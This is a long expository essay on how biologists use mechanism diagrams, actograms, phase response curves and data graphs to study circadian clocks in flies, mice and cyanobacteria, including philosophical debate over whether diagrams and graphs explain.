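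Bechtel, citing Jones and Wolkenhauer, says that even when researchers use computers, diagrams give them a reference point for constructing the equations. In the PER diagram, a modeller can read each symbol for a part as a quantity to track, an arrow into the symbol as a term that increases that quantity, and an arrow out as a term that decreases it. P₂, for instance, has five arrows. Two show PER arriving, from P₁ and from the nucleus, and three show it leaving, by losing a phosphate, moving into the nucleus or being broken down. The equation for P₂ has exactly five terms, one for each arrow. Grouping information by location is most useful here, because writing an equation for one part requires just the information that the diagram has gathered around it.

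An arrow doesn't show whether a rate levels off or keeps rising, or whether n should be 1 or 4, so the modeller has to find these details elsewhere. Two people could start from the same diagram and write different equations, and only one of their models might oscillate.

The diagram remains useful after the modeller writes the equations, because it connects changes in the model with experiments on the animal. If a mutation makes PER break down more slowly, the diagram shows which arrow it affects, and the modeller can lower the corresponding rate and see what happens to the rhythm. Biologists already knew of mutant flies with unusually short or long daily cycles, and Goldbeter tentatively suggested that their PER breaks down at a different rate. Because the diagram links a term in an equation to an arrow, and the arrow to something a protein does, biologists could tell from his suggestion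 what to look for in the flies.

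## Diagrams that show what has to be explained

To choose rates that gave his model a cycle of about 24 hours, Goldbeter had to know already that flies have a rhythm of about that length. He could not have learned this from the arrows in a diagram of PER and its gene. Biologists use other diagrams, mostly graphs, to show the behaviour that a mechanism has to produce. Abrahamsen and Bechtel (2014), in *Diagrams as Tools for Scientific Reasoning*, call these phenomenon diagrams.

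To judge whether a mechanism diagram is adequate, a reader has to know which phenomenon it is meant to explain. A drawing of the heart's chambers and valves can explain why blood flows in one direction, but not why the heart speeds up during exercise, because it leaves out the nerves and hormones that raise the heart rate. Researchers who draw circuits in neural networks likewise have to choose which behaviour a circuit explains.

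### Data and phenomena

The behaviour that needs explaining can differ from what the instruments record. Bogen and Woodward (1988) illustrate the difference in *Saving the Phenomena* with the melting point of lead. An experimenter heats a sample, reads the thermometer as soon as the lead starts to melt, and repeats this many times. Even with good equipment, the readings differ slightly. If the causes of error are independent, roughly equal in size and as likely to raise a reading as to lower it, the average is a good estimate of the true melting point. The experimenter might report 327.5 ± 0.1 °C even if no single reading was exactly 327.5.

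The readings are data, and the fact that lead melts at about 327 °C is a phenomenon. A theory of lead's molecular structure can explain the melting point but not why a particular reading was a little high, since that may depend on the purity of the sample, the gap between the lead and the sensor, or how quickly the observer noticed the change.

Bogen and Woodward expect a real phenomenon to appear in more than one kind of data. When an effect appears with only one technique, scientists suspect that the technique is producing it. In 1973 physicists at two laboratories detected weak neutral currents, a type of interaction between particles. One group found apparent evidence in roughly 100 of about 290,000 photographs of particle tracks. The other used electronic detectors and, in a crucial run, counted 8 of about 330 records as evidence.

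Researchers can also disagree about which phenomenon their data reveal. Brenda Milner and Hans-Lukas Teuber both tested people with damage to the frontal lobes of the brain. Milner concluded that the damage made it harder for people to abandon a strategy that wasn't working, while Teuber concluded that it impaired a kind of coordination between movement and the senses. These conclusions would lead researchers to look for different mechanisms.

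Bogen and Woodward hold that phenomena exist in the world independently of who investigates them. In *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets*, McAllister (1997) objects to combining this view with the claim that phenomena correspond to patterns in data. One reason to worry is that any long record contains many patterns, and somebody has to decide which of them matter. Abrahamsen and Bechtel partly agree, adding that researchers arrive at phenomena only through their own cognitive work, often with the help of graphs. But choosing a pattern is not the same as inventing it. For example, a biologist who chooses to study when a mouse starts running does not determine when it starts.

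### Reading an actogram

An actogram is a graph of when an animal is active. Researchers give a mouse a running wheel and print a short vertical mark each time the wheel turns. The marks for one day run from left to right, and the next day's marks go in a new row underneath. A bar along the top shows when the lights were on and off.

In the invented example below, each row covers 24 hours with one character per hour, and # marks an hour when the mouse ran.

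```
        light       dark
Day 1   ............##########..   light, then dark
Day 2   ............##########..   light, then dark
Day 3   ............##########..   light, then dark
Day 4   ...........##########...   dark all day
Day 5   ..........##########....   dark all day
Day 6   .........##########.....   dark all day
Day 7   ...........##########...   dark, with a pulse of light
Day 8   ..........##########....   dark all day
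Day 9   .........##########.....   dark all day
```

On the first three days the mouse starts running when the lights go off and stops two hours before they come back on. From day 4 the lights stay off. The mouse still runs for ten hours a day, but it starts an hour earlier each day. On day 7 the researchers briefly switch on a light at the hour when the mouse would have started. The mouse starts three hours later than expected, and from that new time it again starts an hour earlier each day.

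The slant formed by the start of activity in successive rows shows the length of the animal's own cycle. If each row covers R hours and the cycle lasts P hours, activity starts P − R hours later in each row than in the row above. Here the rows cover 24 hours and activity starts one hour earlier in each, so the cycle lasts 23 hours. Many actograms have 48-hour rows, with days 1 and 2 in the top row, days 2 and 3 in the next, and so on. Almost every day then appears twice, so a night's running that would be split at the edge of a 24-hour row also appears in one piece.

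Sheredos, Burnston and colleagues (2013), in *Why Do Biologists Use So Many Diagrams?*, use the record of a real mouse, which shows four phenomena:

- The mouse is active at night.
- It keeps a daily rhythm in constant darkness.
- In darkness its cycle lasts slightly less than 24 hours.
- A pulse of light on day 18 shifts the time at which it becomes active.

Each of these phenomena requires something different of a mechanism. A mouse that keeps its rhythm in darkness must have something inside it that generates the rhythm. Since that rhythm is slightly shorter than 24 hours, something must also lengthen it to match when the mouse lives with normal days and nights. The effect of the pulse suggests that light does this by resetting the clock. Goldbeter's model of the feedback loop in flies has no term for light, so a similar model for mice could explain a rhythm in darkness but not how light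 resets it.

A single pulse doesn't show whether light always shifts the clock in the same direction. Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe an experiment from 1984 in which hamsters spent a week with normal light and dark, then a week in darkness. On day 15 each hamster received an hour of light at an assigned time. The researchers plotted the average shift in activity for the six hamsters at each time against the time of the pulse, measured by the hamsters' own clocks. Light had little effect during the hours that were day by those clocks. In the first two hours of the hamsters' night it delayed the next bout of activity. Later in the night it made the next bout earlier, with the largest effect about four hours after activity normally began.

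This graph, called a phase response curve, rules out some simple mechanisms. For example, if light only stopped the clock for an hour, it would always cause a delay. The mechanism must respond differently to the same light depending on where the clock is in its cycle.

### From a blot to a line graph

Molecular measurements need a different kind of graph. In 1990 Paul Hardin, Jeffrey Hall and Michael Rosbash measured the messenger RNA that flies copy from *per*, the gene for PER. They followed it for 120 hours, and the flies spent most or all of that time in constant darkness. They published the results as both a blot and a line graph.

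A blot is an image with a column for each collection time, in which a darker band means more of the RNA. To find the rhythm, a reader has to compare shades of grey in columns that may be far apart. In the line graph, the height of each point gives the relative amount of RNA, and a reader can see that amount rise and fall about once every 24 hours. However, the blot is closer to the original evidence, because it shows whether a band is smeared or the background is uneven, and the line graph does not.

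The same information can be easy to overlook in a table. Abrahamsen and Bechtel point out that in 1868 Carl Wunderlich reported a daily swing of more than 1 °C in human body temperature, based on measurements of over 25,000 people. He put the results in summary tables, and they suspect this is partly why most later researchers cited him only for the average of 37 °C. The daily rhythm is obvious in a line graph of just 20 readings from one person over two days.

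Line graphs are less useful for finding small changes in timing. A reader would have to measure the distance between successive starts to see whether a mouse begins running ten minutes earlier each day. In an actogram, ten minutes a day adds up to a visible slant within a few weeks. But an actogram shows amounts poorly, because a mark means only that the wheel turned. It has no obvious way to show that an RNA is at 60% of its maximum.

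The slant can also mislead. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer published actograms of normal flies and of mutants with unusual rhythms. In darkness, a normal fly had a cycle of 24.5 hours, a short-cycle mutant 19.5 hours and a long-cycle mutant 28.6 hours. With 24-hour rows, the short-cycle fly would have become active four and a half hours earlier in each row, making its daily pattern hard to follow. Konopka and Benzer therefore used 19-hour rows for that fly and 28-hour rows for the long-cycle fly. Each fly's cycle was then about half an hour longer than its row, so all three actograms had almost the same slight slant. A reader who looked only at the slant would think the three flies had the same rhythm.

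### Other ways to draw time

Using one or both dimensions of the page for time leaves less space for everything else. *Representing Time in Scientific Diagrams* (Bechtel, Burnston and colleagues, 2014) describes how circadian researchers have dealt with this. One solution is to show amounts by colour, as in Hiroki Ueda's heat map of 101 genes in a part of the mouse brain. Each row is a gene, time runs from left to right, and red marks high activity. Ueda ordered the genes by when they peak, so the red areas form a diagonal. This diagonal means that different genes peak at different times, whereas a diagonal in an actogram means that a rhythm's period differs from the length of time each row covers.

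Other researchers draw time as a circle, which suits a process that keeps returning to the same state. On a 24-hour clock face, 23:00 is next to 01:00, whereas on a line graph of one day they are at opposite ends. In a Rayleigh plot, each cell gets a mark on the circle at the time when its activity reaches half its maximum. An arrow from the centre points to the average time, and the more the cells' times differ, the shorter the arrow. The plot makes it easy to see whether the cells are synchronized, but it leaves out how each cell's activity changes during the rest of the day.

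Time is harder to show in a mechanism diagram, because the layout already has to show parts and their relations. One published diagram of the mammalian clock shows a single protein, CRY, moving between the nucleus and the rest of the cell. A bar links the events outside the nucleus to day and those inside it to night. The bar is meant to show when each activity peaks, but Bechtel and colleagues point out that a reader could conclude that CRY is outside the nucleus only during the day. Another research group instead drew the mechanism four times, twice for day and twice for night, and changed the positions of the molecules. This takes more space, and the reader still has to work out what happens between the drawings.

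A diagram of the clock in cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, causes a similar problem. These bacteria have a cycle in which a protein gains and loses phosphate groups, and a second cycle in which genes produce more of the protein. Both cycles take 24 hours and run at the same time, but the diagram places the phosphate cycle beside one stage of the gene cycle, as if it ran only during that stage.

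### Do data graphs explain anything?

Philosophers of mechanisms have tended to divide research into two stages, in which scientists first establish a phenomenon and then explain it by finding the parts and activities responsible. If that is right, graphs can describe the phenomenon and provide evidence for a mechanism, but only an account of the mechanism explains the phenomenon.

In *Between Phenomenon and Mechanism*, Burnston (2013) argues that this leaves out what he calls intermediate explanatory reasoning. Researchers measure how quantities inside a system vary together in time and space, for instance by disabling a gene and recording what happens to the rhythms of individual cells. Any account of the mechanism has to fit the relations they find. But these relations don't specify an activity by which one part acts on another, so they are not yet a mechanism.

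In their study of mutant flies, for example, Konopka and Benzer measured walking and also counted how many flies emerged from their pupal cases each hour over four days. A fly emerges only once, so this rhythm is a property of the population. Normal flies emerged mostly in the early morning, even in constant darkness. One mutant strain had no rhythm, another had a cycle of about 19 hours and a third had one of about 28. Konopka and Benzer traced all three mutations to the same gene, which they named *period* (*per*). The mutants' walking rhythms had changed in the same ways, which suggested that one clock controlled both behaviours.

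A graph of emergence in normal flies only describes the phenomenon. Adding the mutants shows that changing one gene changes the rhythm, which explains why one strain has a shorter cycle than another. A defender of the two-stage picture could correctly reply that the mutants' short cycle is another phenomenon that still has to be explained, and Goldbeter's suggestion about how fast PER breaks down was an attempt to explain it. But then whether a graph explains or only describes depends on the question being asked, which the two-stage picture does not allow for.

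In *Data graphs and mechanistic explanation* (2016), Burnston makes the stronger claim that biologists sometimes use graphs of data to explain in ways that do not reduce to supporting or constraining a mechanism diagram. On his view, such graphs show particular patterns in how quantities are related, and some aspects of a phenomenon cannot be explained without them. He distinguishes this kind of explanation from stating a law, and denies that any one type of representation is fundamental to explanation in biology. Philosophers still dispute how describing regularities relates to explaining them. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (2023), Siegel and Craver address recent criticisms on this subject and separate several meanings of "phenomenological law", a term philosophers often use for a generalization that describes a regularity but not what produces it.

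A study of brain cells is a better test of Burnston's stronger claim. When the total activity of a clock gene in a slice of brain tissue stops rising and falling, a graph of the total alone cannot show whether the cells' clocks have stopped or are still running but out of step. For example, if two cells have equal, smooth 24-hour waves that are 12 hours apart, their total stays constant because one rises exactly as the other falls.

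In 2009 Ciarleglio and colleagues recorded individual cells from the brain region that coordinates daily rhythms in mammals. They compared slices from six mice that had two, one or no working copies of the gene for VIP, a molecule that some of these cells release. Abrahamsen and Bechtel report that without VIP, each cell kept its rhythm, but the cells were out of step within two days. With one working copy the cells stayed partly in step, and with two copies fully in step. So VIP helps to keep the cells' clocks in step, but it is not part of the clock inside each cell.

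The graphs cover only six mice, one for each combination of gene copies and lighting, but they show things that a diagram of one cell's clock could not. Drawing an arrow labelled "VIP" between two cells would help, but it wouldn't show how quickly the cells drift apart or what happens with only one copy of the gene. Burnston is right that the quantitative pattern is part of the explanation here. It is less clear that only a graph could provide that part, because a computational model of many connected cells might produce the same pattern from the mechanism.

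Neither set of graphs shows how the effect comes about. The recordings don't show what VIP does when it reaches a cell, and Konopka and Benzer's graphs don't show what *per* does to keep time. In their 1990 paper, Hardin, Hall and Rosbash suggested that *per* keeps time because PER feeds back on its own production.

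## How biologists drew and revised the circadian clock

Hardin, Hall and Rosbash drew their proposed feedback as a mechanism diagram in the same 1990 paper. Biologists have revised the diagram many times since, and for most revisions we can identify what they added, what evidence they used, and what they asked next.

### Before 1990

In 1963, before any clock gene had been discovered, Brian Goodwin drew a feedback loop as a possible mechanism for the circadian clock. He borrowed its layout from a system that François Jacob and Jacques Monod had worked out in bacteria, which controls when the cell makes the enzymes that digest lactose. In Goodwin's diagram, a gene produces messenger RNA, the RNA produces an enzyme, and the enzyme produces a repressor that shuts the gene down. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2013) point out in *Roles of Diagrams in Computational Modeling of Mechanisms* that nobody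 at the time knew which molecules filled these positions in a real clock. It was also unclear whether the loop would keep oscillating. Goodwin calculated that it could, but five years later J. S. Griffith found that it did so only if more than nine repressor molecules had to act together, which biologists consider unrealistic.

In 1971, Konopka and Benzer used mutant flies to identify the first known part of the clock, the gene *per*, but nobody could yet say what it did. A diagram of their results would have shown the gene at one end, the fly's behaviour at the other, and a black box in between. To fill in the box, biologists needed to measure what the gene produced, which they could do only after gene cloning became available.

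### The 1990 diagram

Hardin, Hall and Rosbash found that levels of the PER protein and its RNA both rise and fall daily, with the protein peaking several hours after the RNA. They proposed a feedback loop in which PER inhibits its own production more strongly as its level rises.

Their diagram has a main line from the gene to its RNA to PER, and several possible feedback lines with question marks. Abrahamsen and Bechtel read it as showing alternatives. The feedback might start from PER itself (marked X), an unidentified product of PER (Y), or a behaviour of the fly that depends on PER (Z). It might end at either the copying of the gene into RNA or the translation of the RNA into protein, which makes six possible loops.

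In the loop where PER itself blocks the copying of its gene, a cell with little PER copies the gene freely into RNA. The RNA builds up, and PER builds up some hours later. PER then blocks further copying until both the RNA and PER have broken down, after which copying resumes.

A reader can run one of the rival loops in the same way to see what else would have to be true for it to work. If PER blocked translation instead, PER would still rise and fall, but the cell would keep copying the gene at a steady rate, so it is harder to see why the RNA would rise and fall too. The loop could still be right, but something else would have to happen as well, such as RNA breaking down faster when the cell isn't translating it.

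According to Sheredos, Burnston and colleagues, the 1990 diagram helped biologists envisage how the mechanism might work, showed where they were uncertain, and steered their research. Its question marks were more useful to experimenters than a general admission that the mechanism was unknown, because they marked specific links to test. For example, one question mark is on a line from the fly's behaviour to its gene. If that link is real, a fly that cannot perform the behaviour should lose its rhythm in RNA.

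The question marks covered only the possibilities the authors had thought of, and the answer did not exactly match any of the six.

### What PER acts on

Biologists realized that PER lacks the region a protein needs to bind DNA, so it could not shut down its own gene directly. Either the feedback acted on something other than the gene, or another part linked PER to it.

Researchers found the missing part in mice. In 1994 Martha Vitaterna and colleagues reported a mutation in a mouse gene, which they named *Clock*, that could eliminate the animal's circadian rhythm. The gene's protein, CLOCK, has a region that binds DNA. Other researchers soon found that CLOCK pairs with a second protein, BMAL1, and that the pair attaches to the promoter of the mouse's *Per* gene, the stretch of DNA that controls how often the cell copies the gene. The pair also attaches to the promoter of another gene, *Cry*,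 and switches both genes on. The resulting proteins, PER and CRY, interact with CLOCK and BMAL1 and stop them from switching the genes on.

The fly's clock has the same arrangement with partly different proteins:

| What the pair does | Fruit fly | Mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Binds to the promoters and switches the genes on | CLK and CYC | CLOCK and BMAL1 |
| Builds up and stops the first pair | PER and TIM | PER and CRY |

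In 2001, Stacey Harmer, Satchidananda Panda and Steve Kay published a diagram of the fly clock with these parts, which Abrahamsen and Bechtel compare with the 1990 diagram. In the 2001 diagram, the feedback starts once PER has joined to TIM, and it affects the copying of the gene by preventing CLK and CYC from binding to the promoter. The 1990 diagram was therefore nearly right about where the feedback starts and what it affects, but it showed none of the steps in between.

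In the 1990 diagram, the inhibition line meant only that more PER leads to less production of PER. Machamer and colleagues would call the diagram a sketch, because "inhibits" stood for an activity nobody could yet name. By 2001, biologists could say that one pair of proteins stops another pair from binding to a particular stretch of DNA.

Many later diagrams also show the membrane around the nucleus as a curved line. PER has to join TIM and then cross this membrane before it can affect any gene. Showing the membrane gives readers some idea of why the loop is slow.

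Harmer and colleagues also used question marks, but in two new places. One marked whatever bound to the promoter of *clk*, the gene for CLK. The other marked the clock's output, the route by which it controls genes that are not part of it. Nobody could have drawn the first question mark in 1990, because nobody knew then that the clock involved *clk*.

### Two loops and a disputed experiment

The amount of BMAL1 in mammalian cells also rises and falls, which would be odd if BMAL1 only switched on other genes. Researchers therefore proposed a second loop, in which BMAL1 reduces the activity of its own gene. In the current standard diagram, this loop includes another protein, REV-ERB. CLOCK and BMAL1 switch on the gene for REV-ERB, which suppresses the gene for BMAL1, while proteins called RORs activate the gene for BMAL1.

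Standard drawings now often include the binding sites as well. CLOCK and BMAL1 attach to short DNA sequences called E-boxes, and REV-ERB and the RORs attach to sequences called ROREs. Treating these sites as parts helps answer the question about output, because genes outside the clock have E-boxes too, so CLOCK and BMAL1 can act on them directly.

Once the diagram had a second loop, no one could tell by looking at it whether the clock needed both. Jean-Christophe Leloup and Goldbeter redrew the mammalian clock with 16 changing quantities and turned it into a computer model. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, the model stopped oscillating when Leloup and Goldbeter cut off production of PER, and started again, with a cycle of about 19 hours, when they increased production of BMAL1. In 2011 Angela Relógio and colleagues drew a dashed line across their diagram to separate two groups of loops,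 then held the quantities on each side constant in turn. They concluded that the loops involving BMAL1 were the crucial ones.

On that view, a cell without BMAL1 should have no rhythm, and mice without it do lose their daily rhythm of activity in constant darkness. In 2020, however, Sandipan Ray and colleagues reported in *Science* that many RNAs and proteins in skin cells and liver slices from such mice still cycled about every 24 hours, for two or three days without any outside signal. If they are right, the standard drawing omits something that can generate a rhythm.

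Two groups reanalysed the data and published objections the following year. Katharine Abruzzi and colleagues, who included Rosbash, found far fewer reproducible rhythms than the original paper had reported. Elan Ness-Cohn and colleagues could not reproduce the findings or identify any genes that cycled reliably. Ray's group replied that its critics had simply used a different statistical method, and that other lines of evidence supported the result. It is hard to establish a 24-hour rhythm from two or three days of measurements, because among thousands of RNAs some will seem to cycle by chance. The standard drawing still has BMAL1 at its centre, which seems reasonable for now given how weak the rhythms look on reanalysis.

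### A borrowed loop in bacteria

Biologists who study cyanobacteria had to give up a diagram that showed the circadian clock as a feedback loop. In *Imagining Mechanisms with Diagrams*, Sheredos and Bechtel trace the drawings from 1998, when Masahiro Ishiura and colleagues identified three clock genes, *kaiA*, *kaiB* and *kaiC*. The feedback loop was already well established in flies and mice, and Ishiura's group proposed one for cyanobacteria.

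Their diagram has the genes on the right and the proteins on the left, in a hatched box. The box groups together everything the authors did not understand. It doesn't represent a compartment in the cell, since these bacteria have none of that kind. It contains the three Kai proteins with the word "Interactions" and a question mark, along with unidentified clock components called X and Y. Two more unknowns, α and β, are proteins that bind DNA.

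No experiment had detected X, Y, α or β. The diagram included them because a loop like the fly's needs a delay and something that binds DNA, so if bacteria have such a loop, something must fill those roles. These question marks came from the borrowed schema, whereas the ones in the 1990 diagram marked alternatives the evidence had left open.

Four findings supported the loop. Mutations affecting the rhythm lay in the *kai* genes, the activity of these genes rose and fell daily, the mutations altered this rise and fall, and disabling or overactivating any of the three genes abolished the rhythm. These findings show that the clock needs the genes, but they would also hold if the clock ran on the genes' proteins alone and the daily rhythm in gene activity were one of its effects.

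Two years later, two members of the group published a new version. It dropped the question mark about interactions, because researchers had found that KaiC attaches phosphate groups to itself, that KaiA speeds this up and that KaiB counteracts it. It kept the feedback loop through the genes. In 2005 Takao Kondo's laboratory showed that the phosphate cycle continued in bacteria that could not make new protein because they were kept in the dark or treated with drugs. The laboratory also mixed the three Kai proteins with ATP in a test tube, without any genes, and the phosphate cycle still ran with a period of about a day.

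So the loop through the genes could not be generating the rhythm, although it makes the rhythm more robust in living cells. Timekeeping depended on the interactions that the 1998 diagram had labeled with a question mark.

Biologists then had to explain how three proteins could keep time by themselves. KaiC has two places where a phosphate can attach. In 2007 Michael Rust and colleagues found that it fills them in a fixed order and also empties them in a fixed order:

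neither → first only → both → second only → neither

Each state therefore occurs once a day. If KaiC emptied the second site first, it would pass through "first only" twice a day, and that state would not indicate the time. Each step can also run backwards, so something has to keep the cycle moving in one direction, or it would settle into a steady state. Rust's group proposed that KaiA promotes the addition of phosphates until enough KaiC has reached the "second only" state, when KaiB binds to that KaiC and suppresses KaiA. Tetsuya Mori and colleagues proposed instead that KaiC changes shape and then tends to lose phosphates. Both groups drew their proposed mechanisms and used computer models to check that these could oscillate.

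Sheredos and Bechtel regard even the abandoned diagrams as successes of imagination, because the biologists who drew them had combined the known facts into a mechanism that could have produced the rhythm and that others could test. That seems fair for the 1998 diagram, but less so for the later version, which removed the question mark from the interactions and kept the gene loop. These choices made the mechanism look more settled than it was, and experiments overturned the loop five years later.

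### Finding the part that failed

Lindley Darden, one of the three philosophers who wrote *Thinking About Mechanisms*, describes in general terms how scientists revise a schema when a finding conflicts with it. She compares the work to repairing a machine. Scientists first check that the finding is sound. If it is, they work out which part of the schema is responsible for the conflict, then redesign that part while keeping as much of the rest as they can.

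The history of PER fits Darden's account well. The finding that PER cannot bind DNA counted against one part of the diagram, the line directly from PER to its gene. Biologists replaced that line with a pair of proteins that do bind DNA and kept the gene, the RNA, PER and the overall loop. The dispute over cells without BMAL1 is still at Darden's first step, because the two sides disagree about whether there is a finding to explain.

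The bacterial clock fits less well. The experiments of 2005 did identify what had failed, but it was the loop itself, which researchers had taken over from other organisms. Without the loop as the source of the rhythm, biologists could not explain how the clock kept time, and they needed a new kind of mechanism. The clock's parts, KaiA, KaiB and KaiC, still appear in every later drawing.

A diagram helps biologists diagnose a fault because it separates the parts, so they can check whether each line could have caused it. This works only for faults in what has been drawn. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe a case in which the fault was something missing from the diagram. In 2008 Jesse Stricker and colleagues built an artificial clock in the bacterium *E. coli*, based on the clock in flies. They drew a diagram, wrote a computer model from it, and then used the diagram as a blueprint for inserting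 the genes.

The model had predicted that the clock would run only under a narrow range of conditions, but the clock ran under almost all the conditions Stricker's group tested. Because the prediction had failed, the group went back to the diagram. Its lines were all correct, but it left out several steps that every biologist knows about. Newly made proteins have to fold, join into groups and bind to DNA before they can act. A second diagram and model that included these steps closely matched the bacteria's behavior, and the group concluded that the delays from these steps caused the oscillations.

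The researchers had left these steps out because they seemed not to matter. They hadn't added a question mark as a reminder to check, because people can mark only the gaps they have already noticed.

Darden and Carl Craver have also listed strategies for constructing a schema, such as borrowing a known type of mechanism or working forward from one step to the next. Sheredos and Bechtel object that these strategies, even combined with all the experimental evidence, usually leave several designs possible, so scientists still have to work out how the parts fit together. To find out how scientists do this, Sheredos, Bechtel and their colleagues studied scientists' unpublished drawings.

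### One laboratory's drafts

In *Constructing Diagrams to Understand Phenomena and Mechanisms*, Sheredos and Bechtel studied two papers on the cyanobacterial clock from Susan Golden's laboratory. Each paper's first author gave them the saved drafts of the text and figures, many of them dated.

Mark Paddock and colleagues wrote the first paper between October 2012 and June 2013. It concerned the clock's output, or how a clock made of Kai proteins controls the activity of nearly all the cell's genes even though none of those proteins can act on a gene directly. The genes fall into two classes, one most active around dawn and the other around dusk. Biologists already knew of one route from the clock to the genes, through the proteins SasA and RpaA, but they did not know which of KaiC's four phosphate states sends the signal.

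To find out, Paddock's group removed KaiC and then replaced it with altered versions, each of which imitated one of the four states permanently. This amounts to stopping the clock at a chosen hour. Three of the versions made no difference. The version that imitated the "second only" state, which normally occurs around the middle of the night, lowered the activity of class 1 genes and raised that of class 2 genes. It did so without affecting the route through SasA and RpaA. To see how the two routes were related, the group also considered cells without RpaA:

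| Cells | Class 1 genes | Class 2 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Without KaiC | always high | always low |
| Without RpaA | always low | always high |
| Without either | always high | always low |

The third row is the most informative. Removing RpaA has a large effect on cells that have KaiC and none on cells that don't. The simplest interpretation is that RpaA suppresses KaiC's effect on the genes, so removing RpaA changes nothing when KaiC is absent. Paddock's group concluded that there were two opposing output routes.

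Abrahamsen and Bechtel mention that the authors made more than a dozen working versions of the diagram for this conclusion. The drafts went through four main stages:

- On 4 December 2012 the diagram had all four states of KaiC. A line from the "second only" state inhibited a class 1 gene, and an arrow from the same state activated a class 2 gene.
- By 11 January the three ineffective states had gone, and a plain circle stood for KaiC's cycle. SasA and RpaA were in neither version.
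- From early March the authors added RpaA and brought back all four states, presumably because they didn't know from which one the older route began. RpaA opposed a single output, which they drew as a wavy line without axes. This version went through seven variants and became quite complicated.
- On 11 April they abruptly simplified it. One circle stood for KaiC's cycle and another for RpaA's, and they drew the whole arrangement twice, once for each class of gene. They published this version with minor changes.

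The April version was also more specific. In the March version, RpaA simply opposed the output. In the April version, it opposed KaiC's activating effect on class 2 genes. For class 1 genes, it opposed KaiC's inhibiting effect and also activated the genes directly. This direct activation doesn't obviously follow from the experiments in the table. If RpaA activated class 1 genes directly, one would expect their activity to fall when RpaA was removed from cells without KaiC, but it stayed high.

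The second paper, by Susan Cohen and colleagues, reported a phenomenon: KaiA and KaiC are spread throughout the cell during the day, but at night they gather at one end with KaiB. When the team began writing in March 2014, the data graphs were largely finished, but the summary diagram was not, because it had to show the proteins' locations, their states and the time of day in two dimensions.

Cohen's first draft, dated 7 March, was a single cell cut diagonally into day and night, with only two of KaiC's four states. She also listed other topics the diagram might cover, including respiration and the destruction of proteins, but none appear in the later drafts described by Sheredos and Bechtel. On 6 April she had two alternatives. One kept the single cell, put the four-state cycle in the middle and laid a curve of the amount of KaiC over the top, so time ran from left to right along the curve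 and in a circle around the cycle. The other had four cells, one for each state. Her colleagues preferred the second. By 25 April she had made two more versions, and the group published one of them unchanged. Its main addition was a set of paler KaiC symbols, because a cell contains many copies of the protein and they are not all in the same state at once.

Sheredos and Bechtel point out that Paddock's group started with too much detail and kept having to remove it, whereas Cohen started with too little. In both cases, features of the first sketch were hard to get rid of. The four states came back after Paddock's group had dropped them, and the four cells in Cohen's final diagram still form an oval, left over from the outline of the single cell she had started with.

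They infer that the scientists did not begin with a complete picture in mind. They suggest that researchers who have finished their experiments have what the psychologist Barbara Tversky calls a "cognitive collage", a collection of partly connected pieces that includes numbers, graphs and familiarity with procedures. The collage is enough for the researchers to state their main conclusion, but they find out whether the pieces fit together by making the diagram.

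### Did the drawing do any of the thinking?

Sheredos and Bechtel describe an "epiphenomenalist" view, on which diagrams merely record thinking that scientists have already done in conversation and at the bench. If it is right, the many drafts show only that drawing clearly is difficult. The history of the clock diagram is then a history of what biologists believed, and the question marks recorded their uncertainty but did not guide research.

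Sheredos and Bechtel have two replies. First, the authors had already graphed their data before they started on these diagrams, so they did not have to turn purely verbal knowledge into pictures. Second, the authors plainly had no trouble drawing, since they produced so many diagrams. If neither difficulty explains the months of work, Sheredos and Bechtel argue, the authors must have been working out how their findings were related.

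This is suggestive, but someone who is good at making graphs can still struggle to combine a cell, a cycle and a clock on one page. Much of the work on Cohen's diagram looks like that kind of struggle, because her finding did not change between March and April and the drafts differ mainly in how they show it.

Paddock's drafts are better evidence, because the claim about RpaA became more specific as the drawing changed. But a dated file doesn't show whether somebody had the idea while drawing or drew it after a meeting. The absence of RpaA from the early versions is also ambiguous. In one paper, Sheredos and Bechtel present the first drafts as containing oversights that the scientists had to correct. In the other, they say the scientists expanded the article's focus after January, so the early diagram may have been adequate for the article as it then stood.

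The drafts also show that question marks in a published diagram may not reflect what its authors were unsure of when they drew it. The first figure in Paddock's published paper has dotted arrows from all four states of KaiC to the word "Output?", which suggests that the authors did not yet know which state mattered. But they added those arrows on 13 March 2013, after earlier drafts of their final figure had already singled out the "second only" state. The question had guided their experiments, and they used the question marks to introduce it to readers. A historian who had only the published paper could easily take them for a record of the authors' uncertainty. The same could be true of the question marks from 1990, but these studies include no drafts of that diagram.

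Other evidence makes the sceptic's view hard to accept in full. Abrahamsen and Bechtel describe laboratories where diagrams fill notebooks, sit in stacks on desks and cover whiteboards marked with warnings not to erase them. Few of these drawings reach a journal, so they can't all be meant to communicate finished results. In Stricker's case, the researchers returned to a diagram to find out why their prediction had failed, and changed their account of the mechanism as a result.

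Scientists often draw in groups too, which makes it harder to tell whose thinking a figure records. In *Scientific Diagrams as Traces of Group-Dependent Cognition*, Sheredos proposes that published diagrams can show historians how scientists think in groups. Cohen's drafts suggest that published diagrams show this only partially. The published figure has four cells because her co-authors preferred that version, but she kept using the one-cell version in her talks.

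The drafts suggest how drawing could have helped Paddock's group reach its conclusion about RpaA, though they cannot show that the group needed a diagram. The March versions had one output, so a single line from RpaA was enough. Once the group drew the two classes of gene separately, it had to decide for each class whether RpaA's line should end on the gene or on the line from KaiC.

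## What a diagram may leave out

Stricker's group left protein folding out of its diagram of a bacterial clock, and its model then made a wrong prediction. The diagram also left out the water in the cell and thousands of genes unrelated to the clock, but the group had no reason to add them. Every diagram omits nearly everything about the system it represents. Some omissions ruin an explanation, others do no harm, and a few help by letting a reader see a pattern that the extra parts had obscured.

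### Three drawings of one clock

By 2005 the standard diagram of the mammalian clock had so many parts and loops that nobody could work out its behaviour in their head. Computer models, some with dozens of equations, showed that such a mechanism could keep oscillating, but many researchers still wanted to know why it did. Modellers, including Relógio's group, tried to find the crucial loops but reached opposite conclusions depending on how they had built their models.

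Bechtel's *Explaining Features of Fine-Grained Phenomena Using Abstract Analyses of Phenomena and Mechanisms* describes how Hiroki Ueda and his colleagues instead looked for the answer in the organization of the whole clock by redrawing its diagram.

Ueda's group focused on three kinds of binding sites on the clock's DNA: the E-box, the D-box, and the RORE, which the group calls the RRE. The group put a gene for luciferase, an enzyme that makes cells glow, under the control of each kind of site and recorded when the glow was brightest. In the brain region that coordinates daily rhythms, E-boxes are most active in the day, D-boxes about five hours later, in the evening, and RREs about eight hours later, at night. This suggested that the sites played a central part in the cycle, and that the genes and proteins were just the means by which one site affected another.

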